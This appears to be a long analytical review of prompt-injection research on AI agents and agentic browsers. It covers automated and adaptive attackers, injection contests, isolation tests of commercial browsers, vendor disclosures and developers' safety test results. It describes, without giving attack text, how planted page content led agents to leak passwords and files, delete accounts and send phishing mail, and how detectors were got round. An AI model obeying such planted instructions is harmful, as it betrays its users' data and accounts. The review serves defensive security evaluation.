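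The researchers also tested whether their detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, would stop an adaptive attacker. When it checked each page before Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite read the page, attacks succeeded on 60% of tasks within 8 tries, compared with 79% without the detector. Within 64 tries, they succeeded on 84%, compared with 94%. The detector had blocked 95% of the pages carrying the original injections, so a test with fixed text would have made it look far more effective. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 98% to 91%.

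Users would have had trouble noticing many of these attacks, because the protected agent still finished the user's task in 182 of the 194 cases where the attacker changed something in the agent's sandbox.

### Would a real attacker get that much feedback?

The attacker in this test had more information and control than anyone attacking a stranger's browser could have. It knew the user's request and the page, saw a record of the agent's behaviour, and learned which parts of its goal it had failed to achieve. It could also reset everything and try again under identical conditions.

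An attacker can practise without involving the victim, because anyone can install a public product, create test accounts and try out texts on private pages. The attacker then publishes only the text that works. The feedback may be incomplete, because a commercial browser may show its actions without showing everything its model reads and writes. The attack might also fail if the victim's request and page differ too much from the ones used for practice, or if the vendor changes the model in the meantime.

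Limiting the number of tries might not help much with weaker models, since eight tries were enough for most tasks against the unprotected Flash-Lite. A vendor could make it harder to practice attacks by watching for accounts that repeatedly trigger its detectors, a risk the sandbox attacker didn't face. The tests also left out confirmation prompts and other product safeguards. The results therefore give a fair indication of how easily a well-prepared attacker can manipulate these models, but they probably overestimate how often attacks would succeed against finished browsers.

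Perplexity contributed a year of injections from live browsing, which universities could hardly have collected themselves. But it has a commercial interest in the subject, its own Comet browser was not among the agents tested, and its staff helped train the detector that did best in the comparison. Outsiders should check that comparison. Perplexity's interest is less of a reason to doubt the adaptive results, because they include the same detector's failure.

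### Automated attackers

Revising one text at a time takes many tries for every task. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model, RL-Hammer, to write injections. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. They tested RL-Hammer on InjecAgent, a benchmark that plants text in the output of simulated tools. It succeeded in 98% of cases against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5. None of the simpler attacks they tried for comparison succeeded in more than 3% of cases against GPT-4o, and all of them always failed against GPT-5.

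RL-Hammer's training made about 99,000 attempts on each model it was learning to attack, with eight attempts at each of 310 attacker goals in each of 40 rounds. A company selling access to its model might notice that many attempts. After training, though, new attacks took almost no effort to produce, and Wen and colleagues found that RL-Hammer often settled on wording that worked for many different goals.

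In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained RL-Hammer against two newer models from 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, but it scored 0% against both on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark. The researchers then trained an attacker in a different way. It succeeded against Luna in 69.6% of cases with one try and 93.8% within ten. It succeeded against Terra in 18.3% of cases with one try and 45.0% within ten.

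The zeros were therefore partly due to a weak attacker. They also depended on the benchmark, since RL-Hammer reached a success rate of 36% to 40% against Luna on InjecAgent in *Heads of Security*. Saban failed to break two 2026 models with either hand-written attacks or an automated search, but the search was limited to five tries per case, so this is weak evidence about how the models would fare against an attacker with more resources.

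As in CAISI's repeated attempts, retrying helped much more on some cases than on others. Attacks against Terra succeeded within ten tries in 45% of cases, whereas ten independent tries with an 18.3% chance each would have succeeded in about 87%.

*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated attacker for browsing agents. It watches an agent do an ordinary task, chooses where to plant text, and revises the place and wording if the attack fails. The researchers ran it on imitations of a code-hosting site, a forum, a classified-advertisements site and a database tool, where it could post only what an ordinary user could.

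The test covered 20 combinations of goal, model and agent software, with five runs of each. The agent adopted the attacker's goal in 71 of the 100 runs and completed it in 44. One text planted on the classifieds site led the agent to delete part of a business database in another application. Another text, planted on the code-hosting site, led the agent to sign in to the forum with the user's stored password and delete the user's account.

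Where the attacker planted text mattered because some of it never reached the agent. On the busy forum, other posts soon pushed new ones out of view, but replies to existing posts worked well.

In a direct comparison, MUZZLE's attacks succeeded in 86.7% of runs, compared with 20% for fixed templates from WASP. The true gap is probably smaller, because Syros and colleagues chose goals that MUZZLE had already achieved. The agents also ran older models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and had no dedicated defences against injection. But one successful run took only about 15 minutes, so an attacker would need little time to find a weakness in a similar agent.

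MUZZLE gets its feedback by reading the traffic between an agent on the attacker's own computer and the model the agent uses. This is realistic for open-source agents, but would be harder with a commercial browser that runs most of the agent on the vendor's servers.

### People who keep trying

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people registered to attack a simulated email assistant. They sent it 461,640 emails between December 2024 and April 2025. A winning email had to be among those the assistant read, get past the defences, and make the assistant send a particular message.

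The contestants knew which defences they faced. After each attempt they learned which of these steps had worked, but they could not see what the assistant wrote. They got less feedback than the automated attackers, but more than most real attackers would get from someone else's inbox.

Of 208,095 different texts, about 29,000 made the assistant use its email tool as the attacker wanted, and about 3,000 of those also got past the defences. The emails that detectors caught were much more likely to work on the model than the ones they missed, so hiding an attack seemed to weaken it. Contestants needed five to six times as many attempts against a language model acting as a judge as against ordinary text classifiers.

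When Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed winning attacks from the contest against Meta-SecAlign, 32% succeeded, compared with under 5% on earlier benchmarks. A fixed test can therefore still be demanding if the people who wrote its attacks had to work around real defences. But it can't show how those people would have adapted their attacks to Meta-SecAlign.

In the contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models across 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. This rate counts every failed draft of an attack as an attempt.

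Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while in each scenario at least one participant found an attack that worked. Most individual attempts in such contests fail, but a large enough group usually finds a successful attack. A single criminal has fewer ideas than 500 contestants, but can copy their attacks once they are public.

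Contests have become a regular way to test new models. Gray Swan, the company behind the 464-person contest, ran six rounds of its injection competition between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It has also set up a three-week contest, with large prizes, on the agent software that companies deploy. The results should be better evidence about real products than attacks on a model alone.

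The table lists the main results and the effort each one took. The results use different tasks and units, so each row is best read on its own.

| Attacker | Effort | Fixed or simple attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues' search, against Meta-SecAlign | Large computing budget | 2% | 96% |
| Revised website injections, seven models | Up to 64 tries per task | 0.5% to 4% of tasks | 31% to 95% of tasks |
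| RL-Hammer, against GPT-5 | About 99,000 training attempts | 0% of cases | 72% of cases |
| MUZZLE, older models | About 15 minutes for one successful run | 20% of runs | 87% of runs, on goals it had already achieved |
| LLMail-Inject contestants | 461,640 emails from 839 people | No comparison | About 3,000 texts beat the model and its defences |
| Gray Swan contestants, 13 models | 272,000 attempts from 464 people | No comparison | 8,648 successes, 3.2% of attempts |

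### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

Developers also use automated attackers to improve their agents, by collecting the attacks that work and training the agents to resist them. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points to evidence that even a large collection may contain the same few tricks repeated many times.

He et al. used RL-Hammer and a similar tool, PISmith, to attack a small open model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each set of attacks and tested both copies against attack methods that were new to both. At worst, the copy trained on PISmith's attacks failed on 47.5% of the test tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's failed on 27.5%.

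He et al. think the tools found a trick that worked and kept reusing it. To check, they sorted the successful attacks by technique and measured how well those techniques accounted for attacks from another source. For both tools, the score stopped improving early in training, even as the collections of successful attacks grew. Wen et al. had noticed something similar with RL-Hammer. When they rewarded it for variety, it changed capital letters or added irrelevant text but kept the same basic approach.

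The evidence that the tools repeat themselves is stronger than the evidence that a larger collection produces a weaker defence. The final test had only 40 tasks, and the main result was 19 failures against 11. PISmith's collection also gave the weaker defence in two of the other three comparisons, but all three differed by only one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. As Zorz notes, the researchers picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks.

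PIPETTE, He and colleagues' own tool, earns an extra reward when it finds a working technique that is new to it. After three small models were trained on its attacks, attackers with about 250 tries at each task succeeded on no more than 10% of the same 40 tasks. The models still completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as before. Nobody has yet shown that the method works as well on the much larger models in commercial browsers. Until someone does, a vendor's count of the attacks it has trained against is weak evidence of security unless the vendor also reports how many techniques those attacks cover and how well the trained agent resists new, adaptive attacks.

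## What have tests of commercial agentic browsers found?

Anyone can install a commercial agentic browser, give it tasks on specially made pages and watch what it does. Such a test includes the vendor's software and safeguards, which most of the benchmarks described so far leave out. But someone usually has to run each trial by hand, without seeing what the browser sends to the model. Most of these studies therefore show what an attacker could make a product do, but few measure how often the attack would work.

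### How the University of Washington tested seven products

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Brave's Leo, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI Mode and Perplexity's Comet. They tested Atlas with and without Agent Mode, the setting that lets it act on pages. They assumed that some prompt injection would eventually succeed, and asked whether the browser would still keep websites isolated from each other when it did.

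The questions fell into three groups. The first was about what the agent reads, such as content embedded from another site, other open tabs, and hidden or out-of-view text. The second was about what it does with a page, including whether it reads what the user has typed, types into boxes itself, or runs its own code. The third was about what it keeps from one site when the user moves to another.

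Each test page named a different animal that a fictional Alice likes. The main page mentioned cats, a page embedded in it mentioned horses, and a page in another tab mentioned koalas. The researchers then asked the agent which animals Alice likes. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the embedded page. This method doesn't rely on the agent's description of its own abilities, which may be wrong.

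The testers recorded a "yes" if the agent did something even once, and a "no" only after at least three failed attempts in new chats. A "no" could mean that the software never gave the model the content, or that the model received it but declined to use it. An attacker might be able to change the result with a different prompt, but only in the second case.

The researchers could sometimes tell whether a result came from the browser's design or the model's behaviour. Firefox's design excludes embedded content, because the browser sends the model a fixed request, visible to the user in the chat, that contains only the main page's text. The cause was less clear for Atlas without Agent Mode, which sometimes included embedded content in early trials but never in the final ones. This suggests that the model's behaviour had changed rather than the browser's design.

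### What the agents could read and do

The table gives the main results. "With permission" means that the user has to add the tab to the request.

| Product | Read content embedded from another site | Read another site's tab | Typed into a page when the user asked | Read a password shown as dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through earlier chat | Asked to switch to Agent Mode | No |
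| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

Four products could read embedded content from another site, and the same four could type into pages. An agent that can do both can take private text from one site and enter it on another. Only Edge's agent freely read tabs from different sites, but it couldn't type, which would make stealing text from those tabs harder.

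All seven products read pages as they appeared to the signed-in user, although Atlas in Agent Mode did so only after the user turned on its logged-in setting. Claude for Chrome could also run its own code on any page, including embedded pages, because it is an extension with access to every site. The makers of the other products built the agent into the browser instead.

The result for Chrome is surprising because Google had written in December 2025 that its design keeps the AI from seeing embedded content that comes from sites unrelated to the task. Chrome may have classified the test content as related because the researchers asked about it, or the limit may not have covered the mode they used. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that Google hasn't made clear how the browser classifies content as related, or whether a malicious page could influence the classification.

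Products also change quickly. In the researchers' earlier trials, Gemini couldn't type into pages. It gained that ability in late January, while the study was under way, when Google released a feature called Auto Browse. The table therefore describes the products as of early 2026, and some entries may be out of date.

### The "do what the page instructs" test

The researchers also made a page with instructions to type one harmless word into a text box and another into a password box, then asked each agent to follow them. Atlas in Agent Mode did so. Claude for Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Gemini were able to type but refused, and one said it could not follow instructions in web content.

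These refusals are weak evidence of safety. The page contained an undisguised request, while a real attacker would revise the wording until something worked. There were also only three attempts. If a request had a 20% chance of working each time, three independent attempts would all fail about half the time.

Atlas's compliance is also weak evidence that it is vulnerable to prompt injection. The user had told the agent to follow the page, so Atlas was arguably doing what its user asked, whereas an injection has to make an agent do something its user did not ask for. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe the test as a check of basic responsiveness to page instructions, and it can show little more than that.

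### Data theft on Atlas, and preconditions elsewhere

The researchers demonstrated data theft only on Atlas in Agent Mode. When the user asked for a summary, the attacker's page received text from a different site embedded in it. An attacker's page embedded in another page could also obtain text from the page around it.

The second version is more worrying because ordinary sites often embed advertisements, and a malicious advertisement could target any private information on the page around it. The first version is more limited because most sites that hold private information either block other sites from embedding them or load without the user's login when embedded.

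In Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, the researchers found only the preconditions for an attack. The agents could read across sites and type, but the researchers had no prompt injection that worked on them. They hadn't looked hard for one because they were studying the browsers' isolation, not the models' resistance to injection.

The same preconditions could let one site make the agent act on another, for instance by submitting a form there. The researchers demonstrated part of this with Claude for Chrome, which read instructions in an embedded page and then changed the text of the page around it. It made the change only after the user confirmed it, so this was not a successful injection either.

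A third risk, which doesn't depend on injection, is that Atlas, Gemini and Comet could draw on earlier chats about other sites. Near the end of the experiments, Comet listed animals from pages the researchers had visited throughout the study. A fake banking page could leave a false phone number in the agent's chat history, and the agent might later give that number to a user who asked how to call the bank. The researchers didn't test this example, but they had seen ChatGPT mix up which tab information came from.

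### The dispute over proof

The researchers reported their findings to all seven vendors at least 60 days before publishing. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers called thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox's developers had not replied when the paper came out. The study's website, which Roesner and Kohlbrenner updated in April 2026, lists Firefox both as declining the report and as not replying, so it is unclear whether its developers have responded.

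OpenAI rejected the report even though Atlas was the only product on which the theft worked. The disagreement seems to be about what counts as a complete attack. Roesner and Kohlbrenner call their demonstration a full proof of concept but also say it used a simplified injection.

OpenAI's standard has some merit. An agent that reads embedded content is often doing what its user wants, since someone who asks for a summary may want the whole page covered. A vendor that accepted every report that an agent could read something would receive many reports about intended features. A working attack also shows that the model, the browser and any confirmation prompts all failed to stop it, which a list of capabilities can't show.

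The researchers reply that a browser's isolation shouldn't depend on the model resisting planted instructions. In the four more powerful products, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the model's ability to ignore them.

Browser makers already accept this reasoning elsewhere. Chrome has run different sites in separate processes since 2018, partly because its developers assume that attackers will sometimes take over the process that displays a page and want to limit the damage. By the same logic, the preconditions are a good enough reason to redesign an agentic browser. The study doesn't estimate how many users an attacker could harm today, and the preconditions alone wouldn't be enough to do so.

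The paper recommends avoiding agentic browsers for now. The website only advises caution, especially with Claude for Chrome because it can run code. It rates Brave, Edge and Firefox as more secure but less capable. Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the work through gifts, though the researchers also reported Edge's unrestricted access to tabs.

### How often private data crossed between sites

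In June 2026, Wang and colleagues, who also found agents carrying data between sites with no attacker involved, reported the success rates that the Washington study lacked. Their benchmark, SOPBench, has ten kinds of page that hold private information, such as email, banking and pharmacy accounts. It also has imitations of five sites where an agent might leak that information: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms.

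In the main test, the user first asks the agent to do something with private information on one site. The user then moves to a second site and asks for something ordinary, such as a reply to a post. An attacker has planted text on the second site meant to make the agent write the private information there. The information is still in the agent's working history, so the attacker doesn't need the first site to be open or embedded.

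The researchers ran Atlas and Comet by hand, three times for each of the 50 pairs of sites. The totals below are sums of their published results.

| Product and model | Leaks on Google Forms pages | Leaks on the other four sites | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas with GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 70 of 120 | 99 of 150 (66%) |
| Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28 of 30 | 64 of 120 | 92 of 150 (61%) |
| Comet with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 of 30 | 70 of 120 | 100 of 150 (67%) |

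Comet with GPT-5.4 gave broadly similar results. It followed planted text in most runs, although Comet had refused to follow the page in the Washington test a few months earlier. The tasks differed, and the software may have too, but this is what one would expect if refusing one crude request is weak evidence that an agent will refuse better-crafted ones.

Google Forms probably did worst because the attacker controlled the whole form and the agent's job was to fill it in. On the other sites, the attacker could write only a post, comment or message.

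The figures could be too low for two reasons. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the information the attacker wanted, so partial leaks counted as failed attacks. They also tested Atlas and Comet only with handwritten attacks, because revising the attacks automatically would have taken too much manual work. On the open-source browser BrowserOS running GPT-5.4, handwritten text on the Reddit pages succeeded in about 20% of runs, and automatically revised text succeeded in about 54%.

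These rates could also overstate everyday risk. Every run began with private information in the agent's history, and the agent then visited a hostile page in the same session. Someone who starts a new chat for each task may never meet that condition. The tests of Atlas and Comet also used synthetic pages, although BrowserOS leaked data in 40% to 100% of runs on saved copies of real pages, depending on the model and the sites.

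Wang and colleagues found that BrowserOS could move data between sites even without an attacker. It did so in every run when one site was embedded in another and the user asked for a summary of the whole page, but never when the user visited the two sites one after the other. Accidental leaks, unlike deliberate attacks, may therefore be limited to particular page layouts.

The researchers also built a defence for BrowserOS called SOPGuard. It labels each piece of information with the site it came from and asks the user to approve any attempt to write it on a different site. In the main tests, no data crossed between sites without approval, and tasks took 2% to 6% longer. But SOPGuard uses the model to work out where rewritten information came from, so it still depends partly on the component under attack. An automated search for attacks that mislead this step succeeded slightly more often.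 SOPGuard also depends on users reading the approval requests before accepting them.

### Trust zones and the ways data crosses them

Trail of Bits, a security company, published an assessment of several agentic browsers in January 2026. It divides a browser into four trust zones, areas that should not exchange data freely:

- the agent's chat, including its history
- the outside servers that run the model
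- each website the user visits
- the rest of the internet, including anything an attacker controls

The company then names four ways in which data can cross between zones when it shouldn't. Untrusted content can enter the chat, and so can private data from a website. Information in the chat can also be sent to the wider internet, or it can change something on a website, such as which account the user is signed in to. What an attacker can achieve depends on which combination of these a browser allows.

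| What Trail of Bits demonstrated | Crossings it needed |
|---|---|
| The agent gave the user false information | Untrusted content entered the chat |
| The agent signed the user in to the attacker's account | Untrusted content entered, and the agent changed the user's session |
| The agent revealed part of the chat | Untrusted content entered, and chat data left |
| The agent revealed data from another site, or the user's location | Untrusted content entered, private data entered, and data left |

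The second outcome is risky because a user who doesn't notice the switch could type private information into an account the attacker can read. In another demonstration, a direct message on Instagram led an agent to reveal names of contacts or parts of messages after the user asked for a summary. The agent could send the data to an address the attacker controlled or, if it could type into the page, through the Instagram chat. A rule that only kept sites apart might not block sending data through the chat, because the data would stay on Instagram.

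The table also suggests that a vendor whose browser can't keep hostile text out of the chat can still prevent theft by keeping private data out or by stopping the agent from sending anything. Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins. This would block the worst outcomes but make the products much less useful.

For the longer term, the company proposes keeping a list of every site whose content has entered the chat. The agent could make requests freely while the list was empty, contact only the listed site if there was one, and contact no sites if there were two or more. This rule is stricter than SOPGuard and doesn't rely on a model to trace information. But an agent that had compared flights on two sites couldn't then book one, so vendors would probably want exceptions, and attackers would look for ways to exploit them.

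Trail of Bits doesn't name the products, because the vendors declined to coordinate a disclosure. It also doesn't give success rates. Its demonstrations are good evidence that several products lacked adequate isolation, but users can't tell which ones, and outsiders can't check whether the vendors have since fixed the flaws.

### When an attacker has already taken over a page's process

The studies above involve attackers who persuade the model, while *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum and colleagues, 2026) examines an attacker who bypasses it. Chrome and similar browsers use site isolation, which means they display each site in its own process, a separate running program with few permissions. An attacker who exploits a bug to take over one site's process still needs a second bug to escape that process and reach the others.

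An agent needs to work across those processes. In the products the researchers studied, a trusted background process receives the user's request, contacts the model, directs the agent and exchanges messages with the processes that display web pages. The researchers found that the background process often failed to check where a message came from, so an attacker who controlled a page's process could issue commands as if they were the user.

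Researchers studied two open-source browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven extensions that add an agent to Chrome. One of the extensions, Sider, had six million users. Eight of the nine products accepted forged commands. The exception, WebPilot, could only read and summarise pages. All nine products exposed stored information. Depending on the product, this included the user's name, email address, past chats or the access key for a paid AI service.

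Researchers made BrowserOS reveal the abstract of an unpublished paper from a copy of a conference submission site. They also made the Nanobrowser extension send a convincing phishing email, based on the user's earlier chats, from the user's Gmail account.

To carry out the attack, the attacker must first take over the process that displays a page, which is difficult. The researchers did this with known bugs in an old version of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome and many agentic browsers are built. Those bugs would not have worked on a fully updated browser, but Lee and colleagues count an average of at least one new Chrome vulnerability of this kind every two months from 2023 to 2025. Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers run versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security fixes, which gives attackers more time to exploit each vulnerability.

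Ordinary users are therefore unlikely to face this attack unless a highly skilled attacker targets them or their software is out of date. The result still matters for browser design because the agent removes the need for the second bug. The researchers chose open-source browsers because they could inspect the code. It is unknown whether Atlas, Comet or Chrome with Gemini has the same weakness.

The researchers also tried indirect prompt injection for comparison. Planted text made BrowserOS open the attacker's chosen address in 89% of 100 tasks, and Nanobrowser in 52%. Injections that required several actions in a row consistently failed. However, the researchers describe their injections as simple, and a security firm had already made Comet carry out a longer sequence of actions.

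### Disclosures by security firms

Much of the public information about particular products comes from companies that sell browsers or security software. These companies have the time and skill to find serious flaws, but also a commercial reason to publicise them. They usually report a successful demonstration but not how many attempts failed.

Brave was among the first to test these browsers. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* reported that text planted in a web page could direct Comet's agent. This appears to be the Reddit case, involving a leaked login code, that Iqbal and Hossen classify differently. Two months later, Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) reported that instructions in a screenshot that the user couldn't see could also direct Comet, and that website text could direct another browser, Fellou.

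Brave competes with Comet, and Chaikin and Sahib mention that Brave is developing its own browsing agent. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib says that OpenAI used several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas, a competing browser.

In March 2026, Zenity (2026) announced a group of flaws in agentic browsers that it calls PleaseFix. The main demonstration, described in Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, began with a calendar invitation. When the user asked the Comet browser to accept the meeting, its agent read private files on the user's computer and sent their contents to the attacker. In one version, Comet warned the user only after it had sent the data, and in another it gave no warning.

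A second attack used Comet's access to the password manager 1Password to steal passwords or take over the user's 1Password account. *Zenity Labs Discloses Critical Exploits in Agentic Browsers* (Millares, 2026) reports that 1Password blamed Perplexity's browser rather than its own product. Zenity's co-founder called the problem "an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems", but Zenity sells protection for agentic browsers, so it benefits if companies regard such flaws as unavoidable.

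LayerX tested Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude's Chrome extension. A web page presented a game that counted wrong answers as correct, and the user asked the agent to play. All six agents then copied login details, which were harmless test data, from a private code repository and gave them to the attacker. Claude and Comet had both refused the crude request in the Washington researchers' test, but the two tests may have been run at different times.

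This demonstration is narrower than the headline result suggests, because a user must visit the page and ask the agent to play, and the agent must already have access to something valuable. LayerX doesn't report how often each product failed. It sells protection for several of the browsers it tested, according to TechIntelPro's *LayerX first to support OpenAI's agentic Atlas browser*.

### What vendors have fixed

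The table gives the latest known response to each finding, with a note where only the company that found the flaw has described that response.

| Finding | Told vendors | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Planted page text directs Comet | July 2025 | Perplexity says it has fixed the flaw |
| A calendar invitation makes Comet leak files | October 2025 | Fixed, as the finder confirmed in February 2026 |
| A game makes six agents leak login details | October 2025 to January 2026 | By the finder's account: OpenAI fixed it, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report, and three others didn't respond |
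| Agents read across sites in four products | Early 2026 | Google acknowledged the report, OpenAI declined it, and Anthropic and Perplexity had not replied by publication |
| Agents accept forged commands from a page's process | Before publication in 2026 | BrowserOS fixed it, and the researchers were waiting for the others |

Perplexity's first fixes for two flaws in its Comet browser were incomplete. According to Swipe Insight's *Perplexity Comet AI browser vulnerable to indirect prompt injection attack*, Brave reported the first flaw on 25 July 2025, Perplexity issued a fix two days later, and Brave found that fix incomplete the next day. Perplexity later said that it had worked with Brave to repair the flaw, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. VPN Central's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser*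 reports that the first fix for the file leak did not fully end the problem either.

A rule in the browser's code that blocks the agent from opening local files finally stopped the file leak. The rule works even if the model fully follows an attacker's instructions, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend this kind of protection. It was also fairly easy to add, because few people need a browsing agent to search their computer. But a similar ban on reading one site and writing on another would block many tasks that users want.

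Anthropic's failed patch is harder to judge because LayerX doesn't explain why it failed. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) repeats LayerX's account of the vendors' responses, and Mascellino had asked the vendors for their own. The trade publication CSO described another partial repair to the same extension, in which Anthropic added approval steps for powerful actions. LayerX said that switching the extension to a more privileged mode made the attack possible again.

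A browser can remain vulnerable to other attacks after one is fixed. OpenAI had fixed the game attack by the time LayerX published, but in the same month Wang and colleagues reported that different attack text had moved private data between sites in 66% of their Atlas runs.

A redesign can introduce a similar flaw. After the researchers reported the forged commands, BrowserOS's developers changed how the browser passes requests to the agent. Lee and colleagues found that a web page could also forge commands in the new design, and that the attacker no longer had to take over a process first. A vendor would have to repeat the test after each major change to know whether an old fix still worked.

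## What do the developers' own tests report?

Unlike outsiders, developers can attack a model before its release, read reasoning that the finished product hides, and switch each safeguard on or off to measure its effect. Anthropic publishes attack success rates from such tests. OpenAI and Google have each published a long post on how they protect their browser agents, but neither gives any success rates, so most of the figures below are Anthropic's.

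### Anthropic's browser tests

In November 2025, Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with an automated attacker that tries and combines injection techniques already known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic calculated the success rate only from attacks the model encountered, excluding runs in which the agent never reached the planted text. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the safeguards from the extension's first launch, and 1.4% with improved ones. Both sets of safeguards relied on classifiers that scan what the agent reads and change its behaviour when they detect an injection.

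In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic counted scenarios instead. Attacks succeeded in 1.29% of scenarios, compared with 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5. The November post had reported a rate of 13.8% for Sonnet 4.5 without safeguards. Since the model was the same, the difference between 13.8% and 49.36% reflects how Anthropic tested and counted.

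By mid-2026 the original browser test had become too easy. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in that test worked on Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the added safeguards, and that the company has retired the test. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 listed browser use among the areas where the model's resistance to injection had improved most. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the card reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios.

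Anthropic's replacement test uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Without added safeguards, 3.8% of the attacks that reached Opus 5 succeeded, so the model was still vulnerable in ways the earlier test could no longer detect.

The older safeguards also reduced successful attacks much less on the harder test. In November 2025, the improved safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, a drop of more than 80%. When Anthropic ran the same model on the new test with the strongest safeguards available that November, the rate fell only from 17.6% to 16.7%, a drop of about 5%. A company that had relied on the first result would have greatly overestimated its protection. Stronger attacks are the most likely explanation for the smaller drop, although some test conditions also differed, including whether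 the model reasoned before acting.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a browser test with 110 prompt-injection scenarios, chosen so that the agent always encounters the attack. A program checks whether the attack worked. The agent runs in Anthropic's product Claude Cowork, and the attacker gets ten tries per scenario. Anthropic developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and reused them on the newer ones.

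Against Fable 5.1, 29 attempts succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode combines probes, which scan incoming content for injections, with a classifier that can block an action before the agent takes it. The table shows this test alongside the earlier ones, but the rows don't form a trend because the attacks and units differ.

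| Test and model | Attacker | What Anthropic counted | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 post, Opus 4.5 | Automated, 100 tries per environment | Attacks the model encountered | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Chrome release post, Opus 4.5 | Attacks from professional red-teamers | Attacks that reached the model | 17.6% | 16.7%, with November 2025 safeguards |
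| Chrome release post, Opus 5 | The same | Attacks that reached the model | 3.8% | 0%, with probes and action classifier |
| Fable 5.1 card, Fable 5.1 | Attacks found on Opus 4.7, 10 tries per scenario | All attempts | 2.64% | 0%, with auto mode |
| Fable 5.1 card, Fable 5.1 | The same | Scenarios with at least one success | 9.1% (10 of 110) | 0%, with auto mode |

The result of zero successes in 110 for auto mode is encouraging, but it is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3.3% in similar scenarios, using the Clopper-Pearson method. Nobody revised the attacks against Fable 5.1 or auto mode, so the result shows only that the safeguards stop attacks built for an older model.

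Anthropic also tested three other models this way. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 6.04% of attempts on Fable 5, 2.09% on Opus 5 and 0.28% on Sonnet 5. With auto mode, one attack succeeded on Fable 5 and none on the other two. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and rated them all low in severity, but readers can't judge that rating without seeing the scenarios.

Anthropic has since released two newer models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. The company's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), makes the slightly stronger claim that it is "more resistant". Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the Fable 5.1 figures describe a model that Anthropic has already updated. The Fable 5.2 system card also has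 a section on prompt injection, as the contents of Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), show.

### When one safeguard weakens another

Most of the successful attacks in the browser test of Fable 5.1 were against an older model, which takes over the session when one of Fable 5.1's classifiers is triggered. These classifiers are meant to stop people from misusing Fable 5.1 for hacking or biological weapons. They were triggered in about 16% of attempts, and those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successes.

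Opus 4.8, which takes over when the hacking classifier is triggered, accounted for 20 of the successful attacks. It handled 11% of attempts, or about 120, and roughly one in six succeeded. Of the 920 or so attempts that Fable 5.1 handled by itself, 8 succeeded, or just under 1%. The two groups may have contained different attacks, and attacks developed on Opus 4.7 may work better on a closely related model, so Opus 4.8 may not be that much more vulnerable in general.

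A test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed this. Anthropic included the switch between models for the first time in this card because customers get the same setup. Only the developer could have run a test with the switch, since outsiders can't easily tell which model answered.

### How much the choice of attacker matters

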